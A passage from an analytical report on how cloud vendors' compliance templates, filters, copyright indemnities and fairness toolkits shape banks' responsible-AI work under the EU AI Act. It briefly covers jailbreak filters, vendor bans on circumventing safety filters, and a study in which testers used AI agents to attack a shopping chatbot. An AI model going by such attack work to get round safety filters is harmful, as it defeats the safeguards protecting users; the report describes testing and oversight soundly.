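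The example controls Google Cloud published at the June 2025 launch all concern security and administration. One stops users from having full control of the machines they use to develop models. Others manage encryption keys, scan software for vulnerabilities or log who did what. An outsider can verify all of these, and they would help the bank with the Act's cybersecurity requirements. None concerns whether a model treats applicants fairly or gives correct answers.

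Microsoft likewise describes its AI templates as aligned with requirements "such as monitoring AI interactions and preventing data loss in AI applications". The emphasis on security is probably there because the vendors were selling cloud security and data protection tools before there was an AI Act. It also has a good justification, because a fairness test would be worthless if anyone at the bank could alter the data behind it. But a high score on such a list is mainly evidence that the bank has secured its AI systems, which can still discriminate.

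### Who interprets the law

Whoever writes a template makes legal judgements about which controls represent an article and which actions satisfy a control. Organisations other than cloud vendors also make these judgements. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, for example, goes through the AI Act article by article, states how each provision relates to the framework's own controls, and marks where no control applies. This is still a private reading of the law, but a bank's lawyer can use it to see which provisions need separate work.

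Microsoft now offers software that makes a first attempt at the reading. Microsoft (2025) announced "AI Powered Regulatory Templates", which convert the PDF of a regulation into controls. A preview began in November 2025, and Microsoft has twice postponed the general release, from January 2026 to August and then to October. Microsoft describes the steps:

1. An administrator uploads a PDF published by an official regulator or standards body.
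2. The software scans the file for malware and extracts controls from the text.
3. It maps these controls to improvement actions that already exist in Compliance Manager.
4. The administrator reviews the draft, corrects errors, and adds or removes controls and actions.
5. The administrator publishes the template, and the organisation can start an assessment.

The third step deserves the most attention. If a new law required lenders to explain each refusal to the applicant in person, no existing action might fit, and the administrator would have to write one. Accepting a loosely related action, such as retaining records of refusals, would be quicker, but it would make the new duty look like something the bank already does. The user needs a particular role in the software, but the procedure doesn't require a lawyer to check the result.

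The feature also gives customers more independence from the vendor. If the bank thinks Microsoft's template is too lax on human oversight, it can write its own template with stricter controls. That weakens the claim that vendors dictate the criterion, at least for banks with enough legal staff to do this well. A small lender that buys a template because it has no legal staff is more likely to publish the draft unchanged.

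Templates go out of date when the law changes. When Microsoft changes one of its ready-made templates, customers can accept the update or defer it. In August 2026 Rencore advised customers to check whether the AI Act template reflected the July amendments before relying on it for a formal position. Custom assessments get no template updates from Microsoft. If a bank had created its own template from the original PDF of the AI Act, the old deadlines would stay in it until somebody at the bank corrected them.

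Changes in the law or in Microsoft's products can trigger an update. Microsoft says it may change the mapping or guidance because its products have changed, and that it issues updates when a change affects scoring. A bank's score could therefore rise or fall even if neither the law nor the bank's conduct had changed.

### Microsoft's August 2026 design

A checklist describes a system as it was when someone completed it. Rencore points out that nothing checks whether an agent published last Tuesday follows a control marked complete six weeks earlier. Microsoft's more recent plans address this weakness. *Responsible AI in 2026* argues that as AI systems become more dynamic, "governance needs to become more operational", and it describes tools for testing agents against policies and placing controls inside their workflows.

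In August 2026 Microsoft combined such tools in one design. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* reports that the design has four functions: policy, control, visibility and proof. Suppose the bank has an agent that can change customers' repayment dates. The policy might be that a person must approve any delay of more than 30 days. The control is a checkpoint that stops the agent until someone approves. Visibility means the system records each request and approval. The proof is a report from these records, which might show that a person approved 212 of the 214 long delays the agent granted.

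This would be much better than an uploaded policy document. If an auditor asked about the two unapproved delays, the bank could find them. It would also help show whether every message went through a content filter, which the filter's setting doesn't show.

However, proof that the bank followed its policy is useful only if the policy is good. The records might show that staff approved 212 delays in an average of four seconds each, which would mean the bank followed its policy with little oversight. The design has nine domains, including data governance, security, identity and access, and audit. None is specifically about fairness or the people a system affects. One domain is evaluations, which the bank could use to test for unequal treatment, but it would have to choose the test and the acceptable result itself.

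The evidence also comes mostly from Microsoft's own services. The design combines Foundry, Purview and Defender with Microsoft's products for managing identities and connections between programs. It is partly open: Microsoft has released a toolkit for governing agents as open-source code, and Compliance Manager can cover Amazon's and Google's clouds and connect to services such as Salesforce. But if the bank adds a service that the software doesn't support, its staff have to do the implementation and testing by hand. This makes a system on Azure easier to document as compliant, even if it is no safer or fairer than one built elsewhere.

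Microsoft thus supplies the system, the controls, the records and the report. This makes some practical sense, because the platform's operator has the most complete logs and an outside tool might miss events. But if Microsoft's software failed to record a class of events, the report would probably not reveal the gap. An auditor would need an independent check, such as making a few test requests and looking for them in the log.

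### A starting point that can disappear

The vendors reply that they never offered templates as proof of compliance. Microsoft tells customers that its recommendations "should not be interpreted as a guarantee of compliance" and leaves them to judge whether their controls work. AWS goes further, saying that its controls "aren't intended to verify if your systems are compliant" with best practices for generative AI and can't guarantee that a customer will pass an audit. AWS calls the framework a starting point and lets customers edit it.

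This is a reasonable defence. Amazon can't know whether a customer's chatbot discusses mortgages or recommends recipes, so no list it writes could be complete. A bank with a partial list is also better off than one with none, especially if the list gives each task an owner and a date.

Microsoft's marketing is less careful. *Making AI Apps Enterprise-Ready with Microsoft Purview and Microsoft Foundry* (Dhanapathi, 2026), a post on the company's security blog, opens with "One toggle. Full compliance. No custom code." The post is about connecting Foundry apps to Purview, which helps with audit trails, data classification and retention, but no toggle could determine whether a bank's training data is representative. A compliance officer who reads the scoring documentation will know this, but the executive who approves the purchase may have read only the blog post.

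Amazon's Audit Manager closed to new customers in April 2026 and has been in maintenance mode since. AWS still supports existing customers and fixes faults, but it won't add frameworks or release new versions of the existing ones. The generative AI framework will therefore stay at its second version, which dates from June 2024, a month before the EU published the AI Act. The bank could go on passing all 72 automated controls for years while the law and the technology changed.

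As the nearest replacement, AWS lists "Operational Best Practices for AI and ML", a set of rules that runs in another of its products, AWS Config. Like the other templates AWS recommends in place of Audit Manager, this set covers only technical settings. Unlike Audit Manager, AWS Config doesn't show inconclusive evidence, because it ties each piece of evidence to a compliance status. Its dashboard does give an overall score.

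Such a switch could improve a bank's figures without the bank doing any work. If the new list kept the 72 automated controls and dropped the 38 manual ones, the bank's score would rise from 65 to 100 per cent. The actual replacement has its own rules, so the numbers wouldn't match exactly, but it would also leave the manual controls out of the total. AWS directs customers who need a full compliance system to partner companies such as Vanta and Drata.

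Audit Manager also keeps evidence for only two years after collecting it, whereas Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A provider that wanted to use the old evidence to support its documentation would have to export it before the two years ended.

When such a product closes, customers who relied on the vendor's criteria lose more than those who wrote their own. A bank that wrote its own controls from the NIST framework and used Audit Manager to collect evidence can move those controls to other software. If the bank had instead adopted Amazon's 110 controls as its definition of responsible AI, it would now have to maintain that definition itself or find another one.

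## Why customers and integrators choose the vendor's tools

A bank could write its own controls and pay an outsider to test its models instead of depending on a vendor's checklist. But the vendors' default settings and contracts give the bank reasons to keep the tools that come with the platform, and cost and insurance may give it more. The consultants it hires have their own reasons to recommend the same tools.

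### Settings that nobody has to choose

A bank using Azure gets Microsoft's content filters by default, including filters for known copyrighted text and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

The bank's developers can create their own filter, adjust its severity levels and attach it to a model without asking Microsoft. Switching filters off is harder. According to the November 2024 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and nobody else could become one at that time. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, forum user nonplasmic (2025) complained that the filters were too strict and that Microsoft had rejected a request to remove them. Microsoft has a good reason for the restriction, since the people who want a filter removed are often not the people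 it protects.

Inside the bank, an engineer who loosens the violence filter may also have to justify the change if something goes wrong, but nobody is likely to ask a colleague why they left it at the default setting of medium.

On the other two clouds, Amazon's and Google's, most such filters are off by default, so customers who never change the settings go without them. But both companies' contracts give customers a reason to turn some on.

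### What a customer must do to keep its copyright cover

Suppose the bank uses a language model to write guides for its customers, and a guide to mortgages repeats three paragraphs from a newspaper. The newspaper sues. All three vendors offer an indemnity against such claims: they promise to defend the bank and pay the resulting damages, provided the bank used certain safeguards.

Microsoft's version is the Customer Copyright Commitment, which Microsoft extended to the Azure OpenAI Service for customers who put its required guardrails in place. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions. For an application that writes open-ended text, the customer must:

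1. include a standing instruction that tells the model to avoid infringing copyright;
2. test the application for output that reproduces other people's content, deal with any "significant ongoing reproduction", and keep the report;
3. set the filter for known copyrighted text to block, not merely to flag;
4. set the jailbreak filter to block.

If the bank makes a claim, it has to prove that it met every condition. The rules for code are a little looser, because the filter may flag a match as long as the customer then complies with the licence the filter cites. For image generators, the customer needs only the instruction and the test report. Some customers choose to show text before the filter finishes checking it, and since May 2024 Microsoft hasn't covered text that the filter flags afterwards. When Microsoft adds a condition for an existing product, customers have six months to meet it.

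Azure's defaults include both filters, so a bank that leaves them alone only has to write the instruction and run the test. A bank whose guides never quote song lyrics would gain very little by switching off the copyrighted-text filter, and it could lose its cover.

None of the conditions concerns hate speech, invented facts or unequal treatment of applicants. That is natural for a copyright indemnity, and Microsoft points out that the list doesn't cover everything responsible use requires. But the strongest contractual incentive therefore applies to copyright risk, which matters much less to a refused borrower than discrimination does. Only the testing condition requires anybody to look at the application's results, and Microsoft doesn't define "significant", so the bank has to interpret the contract much as it has to interpret Article 10.

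Amazon and Google use broader wording:

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the indemnity covers | Output of Azure OpenAI and other listed products | Output of Amazon's own models and listed services | Output of Google's own models and listed services |
| Safeguards the customer must use | The four above, for open-ended text | "Available filters and other tools", plus Amazon's instructions | Source citations, filters, instructions and other tools for responsible use |
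| Examples of claims it excludes | Text that the filter flags after display | Trademark claims, infringing inputs, infringement caused by the customer's own fine-tuning | Trademark claims from use in trade, output the customer should have known was infringing |

Under the service terms of May 2026, AWS (2026) does not have to indemnify customers who "interfere with or fail to enable available filters and other tools". The clause doesn't name the filters. Bedrock has no dedicated filter for copyrighted text, so the bank's lawyer would have to decide whether "available filters" includes one for hate speech. A cautious lawyer would probably ask the engineers to switch on more than the clause strictly needs. The indemnity is valuable enough to justify some caution, because AWS exempts it from the contract's cap on damages. AWS also forbids customers from intentionally circumventing safety filters,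 whether or not anyone sues.

The Google clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* withdraws the indemnity if the customer "disregards, disables, or circumvents" the tools Google provides. (This wording predates May 2026, when Google Cloud renamed one of the clause's terms.) A customer who never turns on a Gemini filter that is off by default hasn't disabled it, but might have disregarded it. In *Shared fate*, Google Cloud executives Suggs and Venables (2023) announced that the indemnity applies "assuming your company is following responsible AI practices like the ones described above". The practices they had described were avoiding intentional infringement of others' rights and using tools such as those that cite sources. Google thus makes using its tools part of what "responsible AI" means, and makes the indemnity depend on it.

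Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, a newsletter article on the 2023 terms, concluded that reassuring corporate legal teams was apparently a key motive for them. That fits how such a clause would work inside a bank, where the data science team might prefer another company's filter but the lawyers would want to keep the vendor's on as well. The conditions set a minimum and don't forbid a second filter, so the bank could use both.

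The indemnities also favour the vendor's own models. Google Cloud's list of indemnified models includes Gemini, Imagen, Veo and other Google models. AWS's list of May 2026 named Amazon's models and services, while other developers' models on Bedrock come under those developers' terms. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in its *Change record* (2026) that Amazon added three more of its own services in August 2026, including two AI agents. Pre-release features can be excluded from indemnities. Google (2026) gives no indemnity for such features in its Workspace office software and limits its liability for them to $25,000 or less.

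### Cost and insurance

A bank that already pays for Azure can start on a compliance template without finding a new supplier. Microsoft charges extra for its AI templates, but an independent assessment requires work from the bank on top of the assessor's fee. The bank has to choose an assessor, check the assessor's security, and arrange access to the model and to applicants' data. Suppose the template takes ten days of the compliance officer's time, and an outside test of the loan model costs as much as fifty days of her time. The template costs a fifth as much, but it can't reveal that the model refuses qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another, which the test might.

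AWS's terms place a small burden on outside testing. Customers may benchmark AWS's services or let somebody else do so, but they must give AWS all the information it needs to repeat the test. Sharing that information is good scientific practice, but the requirement may deter a testing firm whose business depends on a secret set of test messages, because the set would lose much of its value if a vendor could tune a filter to it.

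The savings from a bundled tool can shrink later. AWS Config, which AWS recommends in place of Audit Manager, collects less exhaustive evidence and has no direct equivalent of Audit Manager's exportable audit report. A bank that switches to Config can export individual records through a query tool, but it may have to write its own scripts to produce audit reports.

The evidence on insurance is much thinner. The Insurance Services Office's new exclusions for generative AI, forms CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, became available for standard American liability policies on 1 January 2026. They appear in an article summary in *EU AI Act Enterprise Compliance*, a guide from EPC Group, a consultancy that configures Microsoft's products. Insurers decide whether to attach the forms to a policy, and a European bank's policy may have quite different wording. The summary also mentions that six insurers told EPC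 Group what they require before they renew cover for AI, but it doesn't name any vendor's tool as a requirement. Those conversations were private, and the firm reporting them sells governance work.

Insurance exclusions could still make the conditions on vendors' indemnities harder to ignore. If the bank's liability policy stops covering lawsuits over AI-written text, the vendor's indemnity may be the bank's only remaining protection against a lawsuit by the newspaper.

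Insurers could also draw customers away from the vendors' tools. An insurer loses money when a filter fails, so it has a reason to ask how often the filter fails, as well as whether it is on. If insurers charged less for systems with good independent test results, the outside test of the loan model might pay for itself. Some certification schemes for AI agents combine testing and insurance in this way.

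### What an integrator sells

Many banks leave the choice of tools partly to an integrator. EPC Group, for example, claims in its guide that most of the compliance work for the AI Act "maps cleanly to Microsoft platform capabilities". It suggests ways to meet nine articles of the Act, and for seven of them it proposes a Microsoft product. The exceptions are human oversight, for which it proposes a workflow with compulsory human checkpoints, and conformity assessment.

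| Duty | EPC Group's main answer | What the bank would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Purview's data protection labels and automatic classification | Whether past borrowers represent current applicants |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Retention policies in Purview Audit | Which events in the loan model to record |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A workflow with compulsory human checkpoints | Whether loan officers really consider the cases they approve |
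| Accuracy (Article 15) | Tests in Microsoft Foundry | What error rate is acceptable |

The guide goes further than the table in places. Under Article 10, for example, it also recommends documenting the sources of the training data and using Foundry to test for bias. But a sensitivity label on a file of loan records shows how confidential the file is, not whether it contains enough borrowers under 25.

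The guide has errors that could cost a client money. It treats assessment by a notified body as compulsory for high-risk systems and includes an offer to prepare the paperwork. Under Article 43, providers of lending and hiring systems assess their own systems, so the bank would be paying to prepare for an assessment it doesn't need. The guide also describes Article 17 as the rule on monitoring a system after its release, but that article covers quality management. It still tells firms to finish "before August 2026", a few lines after giving the new date of December 2027.

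EPC Group sells this work for a fixed fee, which lets a client budget for it but also discourages open-ended investigation. Suppose an integrator charges €50,000 and its staff cost €1,000 a day. If it configures the software and fills in the documents in 30 days, it keeps €20,000. If it spends ten more days watching how loan officers use the scores, it keeps €10,000, and it may find a problem that takes another ten days to fix. A conscientious firm might do the extra work anyway, but it would earn less than a competitor that didn't.

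Both sides also need to know when the job is finished. The contract can specify that every action in the template needs an owner, evidence and a status of "passed", and the client can check this in an afternoon. They would find it much harder to agree on whether oversight had become effective. EPC Group's list of deliverables ends with a written assessment of compliance "suitable for regulatory review", which the client can file.

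Vendors reward integrators for staying on their platforms. Under the partner programme that Microsoft introduced in 2022, a consultancy earns partner status by collecting points for winning customers, training certified staff and increasing customers' use of Microsoft's cloud. Amazon's partner tiers also depend on certified staff and completed projects, and Amazon helps fund some of its partners' work. These programmes have a legitimate purpose, because clients want consultants who know the software. But a consultancy earns no points for advising a bank to use a simple scoring formula on its own computers, even if the formula would be easier to oversee.

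### Deloitte's part in Amazon's checklist

Firms that sell advice sometimes also help write the checklist. At launch, AWS credited the first version of its generative AI framework to its own experts, with "additional review by global audit and assurance firm Deloitte, an AWS Partner". In its guide to the second version, AWS credits "input from Deloitte". AWS doesn't specify which controls Deloitte changed or whether it paid Deloitte for the work.

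In the launch announcement, AWS said the framework was meant "to shape customers' minds" towards using the new technology with discretion until regulation matured. It also quoted a Deloitte partner, Christina DeJong, who expected that it would "become important to see standard controls" against risks such as toxic or invented output. A vendor and an audit firm were thus openly offering a provisional standard while there were no official ones.

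Deloitte's involvement probably improved the list. Auditors know what evidence other auditors will accept, and engineers working alone might have written controls that nobody could verify. But the same kind of firm may also install the framework for one bank and give an opinion on another bank's controls. Suppose the list doesn't ask for a comparison of approval rates between ethnic groups. An auditor whose own firm reviewed the list has less reason to suspect a gap in it, and would have to criticise colleagues to point one out. Deloitte also had several people on the European standards committee, so its thinking could influence the process at more than one stage. AWS's account doesn't show that Deloitte ever installed or audited this framework for a client, so it is only a possibility that one firm has reviewed, installed and audited it.

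Amazon also sells advice through AWS Security Assurance Services, which helps customers run regulated workloads on Amazon's cloud. One of the announcement's three authors worked there. Under the service's terms, the customer is solely responsible for testing and deploying whatever it recommends.

Audit firms must follow independence rules. EU Regulation 537/2014 bars the firm that audits a bank's accounts from designing or implementing the bank's financial IT systems, or its internal controls over financial information. A loan model that feeds into the bank's estimate of future losses would probably count as such a system, but a customer chatbot probably wouldn't. When a firm gives a formal opinion on something other than accounts, such as AI controls, the international ethics code for accountants requires it to be independent of the client and to address the risk of reviewing its own work.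 Bodies accredited to certify management systems, including those under ISO/IEC 42001, may not sell consultancy on such systems. The AI Act has similar rules for notified bodies.

These rules all concern the relationship between the checker and the organisation it checks. They don't stop a firm from helping a cloud vendor write a list of controls and then checking the vendor's customers against it, provided that the firm is independent of each customer. They also don't apply to a consultancy that writes an informal assessment and never calls it an audit or a certificate, or to the bank when it assesses its own loan model.

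### Reasons to look beyond the vendor

A bank that relies on the vendor's tools still carries most of the legal risk. The indemnities described above cover intellectual property claims, so they don't help if a refused applicant sues for discrimination. Under AWS's terms, customers are responsible for ensuring that their use of AI complies with the law, and Clarify's output is "not determinative of the existence or absence of statistical bias". A bank that gave a regulator a clean Clarify report as proof of fairness would be claiming more for the tool than Amazon does. Once the high-risk duties apply, a serious breach could cost the bank up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

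The people who choose the tools may not weigh that fine against the price of a proper test the way a rational bank would. A manager whose bonus depends on launching the loan model by March will notice a delay at once, whereas a fine might come years later and out of a colleague's budget.

A customer that uses several clouds also has less reason to rely on any one vendor's tools. Suppose the bank runs its loan model on Azure, its chatbot on Bedrock and its fraud detection on Google Cloud. With each vendor's native tools, it would have three lists of controls and three incompatible meanings of "High". A single list of its own would be easier to manage, and the bank could keep it if it changed supplier. It would still need Amazon's filters to get Amazon's copyright cover, though, so using several clouds makes it easier to drop a vendor's checklist than its filters.

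Independent governance platforms sell a common list of controls that customers can use across clouds. Credo AI, an American company, offers software that maps a customer's controls to the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, whichever cloud the systems run on. It has no cloud to promote, which removes one conflict of interest. But like the cloud vendors, it sells to the companies whose compliance its software records, and those companies want to be found compliant. Its list is also a private company's interpretation of the law, as the cloud vendors' lists are.

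Such platforms may also depend on the clouds for evidence. In 2025 Microsoft announced that test results from Foundry could flow into software from Credo AI and a Finnish competitor, Saidot. This saves customers from copying results by hand, but if the Foundry test compared only men and women, the independent platform would receive only that comparison. The bank gets a second opinion on which controls it needs, but it has to commission another test to get a second opinion on the model.

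### Whether the incentives change anything

The terms and guides show what vendors reward, but not how many customers respond. For the copyright filters, Microsoft could compare the share of customers who set them to block before and after 1 December 2023, when its conditions took effect. The comparison would need to account for any changes in the defaults or the mix of customers. Bedrock customers start without a guardrail, so Amazon could count how many create one. Neither company's terms or guides include such figures.

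Even a large effect on settings wouldn't prove that anyone was better off. If every bank on Azure switched on the copyrighted-text filter, newspapers might gain a little, but people refused loans would gain nothing. To learn whether bundled tools lead to worse loan decisions, a researcher would have to compare banks that used only the vendor's toolkit with similar banks that also paid for independent tests, and count the faults each group found and fixed.

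Bundling a tool with a cloud platform can attract customers, but it isn't always enough to keep the product growing. Audit Manager was built into Amazon's platform, yet Amazon closed it to new customers, explaining that investing in AWS Config would give them a better and more integrated experience. That explanation doesn't show how many people used the framework.

Integrators could supply some of the missing evidence, since they see many clients before and after a project. EPC Group reports that it refined its method over more than 23 engagements, but not how many faulty models those projects uncovered or how many systems clients changed or abandoned as a result.

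## How companies use the toolkits in practice

A bank with good reasons to use its vendor's toolkit may still not use it, or may use it badly. The fullest evidence on what practitioners do comes from the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies up to August 2025, most of them based on interviews.

Deng and colleagues started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They probably missed little of the academic literature, but most of the studies concern predictive models, such as the bank's loan model, and only nine included participants from Asia. The review puts the share of studies with American participants at about 80 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another, so its smaller counts may also be unreliable.

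All nine reviewers had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Five work for Microsoft, whose Fairlearn is one of the toolkits they describe. They hardly promote it, though, since much of the review is about what goes wrong when people use such tools.

### What changed after 2022

Studies from before 2022 consistently found that practitioners knew little about toolkits such as Fairlearn, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If Tool. Many participants had never heard of them until a researcher showed them one. Studies published since 2023 describe people who use these toolkits in their daily work, and Deng and colleagues cite two that found frequent use in audits of AI products. In one study, fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers encouraged them to learn the tools. Others were adapting the standard SHAP and LIME charts to show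 the inputs their colleagues or clients cared about.

Some companies turned voluntary principles into mandatory checklists and internal audits, and others built the NIST framework into their procedures. At some firms, managers began judging staff partly on how well they documented model tests.

The change may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier and later studies recruited different kinds of people. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), which Deng also worked on, is one of the studies behind the finding of low familiarity. It recruited interviewees who had never used a fairness toolkit, so their inexperience can't show how rare the toolkits were. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) recruited partly through the toolkits' own chat channels in spring 2022, and 20 of its 30 participants had already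 used one.

Suppose 30 per cent of data scientists used a fairness toolkit in both 2021 and 2024. A 2021 study that excluded toolkit users would have found none, while a 2024 study of fairness specialists might have found that nearly all of them used one. Comparing the two studies would suggest rapid growth, even though the share of users had not changed.

One study in the review avoids this problem because its author interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. That makes a real change more plausible, but the shift was in attitudes, and the study doesn't show how many of them ran a toolkit. Use has probably grown since 2022, but the size of the increase is unknown.

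*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to conclude that tools for putting AI ethics into practice are "rarely, if ever, used in industry". The research team included staff from the consultancy Accenture, so this isn't just an academic view. But the paper uses the word "toolkit" for guidelines and blueprints as well as software. A data scientist can add Fairlearn to an existing program in a few lines, whereas a team has to meet to work through a long guide to ethical design. The code may well have spread further than the guides, although Deng and colleagues report growing use of both.

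### What people do with a toolkit in front of them

Interviews about daily work depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. A few researchers instead gave practitioners a toolkit and a task and watched how they used it. The three best-known studies of this kind are from 2020 to 2023, so they cover older versions of the software, but the habits they found don't depend much on the version.

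*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* reports on 11 practitioners who thought aloud as they worked, and on an anonymous survey used to check how general the results were. Most of the 11 copied code from the toolkit's tutorials. Programmers often learn this way, and it does little harm if they then change the parts that don't fit. But some participants changed the problem to fit the tool. Suppose a bank wanted to predict how many months a borrower would take to repay, and the tutorial covered only yes-or-no predictions. A data scientist could get the code to run by predicting whether the borrower would repay within a year, but the fairness figures would then apply to a different prediction from the one the bank wanted.

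Some participants also tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which does little if other inputs, such as occupation and working hours, reveal much of the same information.

In a longer test, Balayn and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to explore whether a model could predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Ten had no practical experience of fairness work. These ten did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on either Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and then worked on a similar problem about the use of medical services. The other 20 did only the first task, with the toolkit they knew best.

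The toolkits helped the beginners. On the first task, they didn't naturally consider fairness, but after the tutorial they discussed how the model's outputs might be unfair, how the fairness metrics conflicted, and what they might do about it. One said a quick check could reveal something they hadn't thought of. The experienced users valued the toolkits for saving time and for giving them something to show colleagues who couldn't read code.

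But 12 of the 30 applied every fairness metric the toolkits offered without asking what each one meant. They called the model satisfactory once certain metrics reached often arbitrary values.

| Experience with fairness work | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Some | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| Extensive | 11 | 2 (18%) |

In the earlier loan example, someone who ran all the metrics and looked for acceptable values would find two, the disparate impact ratio and the averaged error gap. They could put those two in the compliance file and label the model "fair", despite the large gap between qualified applicants in the two groups.

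Deng and colleagues describe these participants as trying to "falsely justify" a model's fairness. Inexperience seems to fit the original study's findings better, because people who knew more about fairness made the mistake less often. Employers can fix inexperience with training more easily than they can fix dishonesty. Working with researchers or interdisciplinary teams seemed to help most. All ten participants who had done so chose metrics to suit the case, while half of those who had learned the metrics mainly from the code looked at every metric without considering what it meant.

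The toolkits had no visible effect on whether participants thought about harms beyond unfair outputs, such as whether a hospital should make the prediction at all. It also didn't matter much which of the two toolkits they used. If that result holds more widely, replacing Microsoft's library with IBM's would change little, and a company would gain more from changing who works with the data scientist.

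This was a small qualitative study, so the percentages in the table are weak evidence about data scientists in general. The participants were unpaid volunteers who mostly wanted to learn about the subject, and they had no manager waiting for a launch. Ordinary employees might be less careful. The interviewers' questions also prompted people to think about fairness, and one beginner credited the conversation more than the toolkit, so the questions may account for some of the improvement between the two tasks.

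Explanation tools have a similar problem. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft, tested SHAP and a method in Microsoft's InterpretML package that draws a separate curve for each input. The researchers interviewed six data scientists to identify common faults in data and models, watched 11 others try to find such faults with the tools, and then surveyed 197 people. Data scientists put too much trust in charts they didn't fully understand, and some explained away behaviour that should have made them suspicious.

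Suppose a chart shows that the bank's model strongly favours applicants who are exactly 41. The likely cause is a fault in the data, perhaps missing ages filled in with the average. A data scientist who trusts the chart may instead explain the pattern by supposing that people settle down at 41, and leave the fault in place. The chart helps her notice a pattern she might otherwise have missed, but its polished appearance also makes a wrong result easier to believe. According to Deng and colleagues, studies from 2023 to 2025 repeatedly found the same over-trust.

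A September 2026 experiment suggests that newer tools can lead people whose task is to find faults to use less of their own judgement. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues asked 71 people to test a shopping chatbot with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and testers tried a wider range of attacks. But they frequently accepted the AI's judgements and draft reports with little change. Testers therefore found more faults with the agents' help, but the record contained less human judgement. A company that values both would have to decide which steps to leave to people.

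These studies come from a small circle of researchers. Deng and Balayn are the review's first two authors, two of its other authors worked on *Interpreting Interpretability*, and four of the review's authors, including Deng, worked on the 2026 experiment. The review therefore doesn't independently confirm the other studies' results. However, the studies used different tools and tasks, and each researcher had good professional reasons to find that toolkits worked.

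### What gets in the way at work

More than 120 of the 161 studies found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training for responsible AI work, and more than 120 mentioned weak support from their employers. More than 100 found that tools, guidelines and policies were too general for the particular product or industry. The complaints are very common, but these figures are counts of papers rather than companies, and a problem that appears in 120 papers might still be mild at most firms.

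People who wanted to use fairness toolkits often didn't know the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity, although the choice between them decides whether the bank's loan model looks fair. Data scientists also had trouble explaining a SHAP chart to compliance staff, who had trouble turning a policy into instructions that an engineer could follow. When the bank's compliance officer receives a dashboard report, she and the person who sent it may therefore both be unable to explain the main figure.

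General-purpose tools fit some industries badly. Lenders have their own legal definitions of discrimination and face limits on collecting data about ethnicity, and standard libraries don't account for either. People who build chatbots want to test whole conversations, including for emotional manipulation, but most fairness libraries were designed for classification models. The vendors' written advice is also too general. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations struggled to apply the responsible AI guidelines published by large technology companies, largely because the guidelines weren't tied to particular stages of development.

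Like the dashboards, most tools test the model's outputs. They offer little help with choosing the problem, labelling the data or selecting the inputs. An output test is easier to sell to many customers because it needs only a column of predictions and a column of results.

Other formats can help with the earlier stages. In a project that RAi UK funded, managers at the software company Kainos tried printed cards with questions about responsible innovation and answered a weekly survey for eight weeks. The cards prompted people to ask whether AI was the right tool for the job, and handling them seemed to engage people more than reading points on a board. The managers worried about the extra time and how clients would react. Kainos was a partner in the project, so the test wasn't independent, and it didn't measure whether any product improved. At the telecoms company Nokia, Constantinides, Bogucka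 and colleagues (2024) thought toolkits built for engineers left out other staff, so in *RAI Guidelines* they wrote 22 guidelines based partly on the AI Act. Fourteen researchers, engineers, designers and managers at a large technology company tried the guidelines and found them usable across these roles.

Cards and training don't help much if nobody has time to use them. Practitioners described teams with too few staff, tests squeezed into a product team's schedule, and resistance from managers when the work might delay a launch. Specialists in fairness testing said they had done only superficial checks for bias when they could have gone deeper. The problem was worse at start-ups, because few could afford a dedicated team.

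Under such pressure, practitioners feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. One participant in the study by Balayn and colleagues said that fairness "for many companies is just a small checkbox". This is closer to direct evidence for the sufficiency claim than an outsider's warning, because practitioners do the work themselves. It is still an opinion about companies in general, and people who care enough about fairness to join a study may judge their employers harshly.

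Some studies of regulated industries found that organisations in finance, human resources and healthcare often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the skills or support to do it. A bank could have a policy that requires a fairness test, a toolkit that runs one and a file that contains the result, but no one who can tell whether the test was suitable. Deng and colleagues compare this symbolic compliance with Edelman's account of American employers and think that the same process "may already be emerging" in responsible AI. They are right to be cautious, because none of these studies tested whether courts or regulators accept symbolic compliance.

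The review also found that staff often used the prospect of regulation to win money and people for responsible AI work, even before any rule took effect. A compliance officer at the bank can do the same with the December 2027 deadline. The bank would then decide whether to spend the money on a proper test of the loan model or on a consultant to complete the template.

### Who tests the models in American hospitals

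Hospitals have faced a similar choice for years. Most American hospitals keep patient records in software from a large supplier such as Epic, and the same supplier often sells models that predict which patients will deteriorate. Like a cloud vendor, the supplier may provide the platform, the model and the figures on how well the model works.

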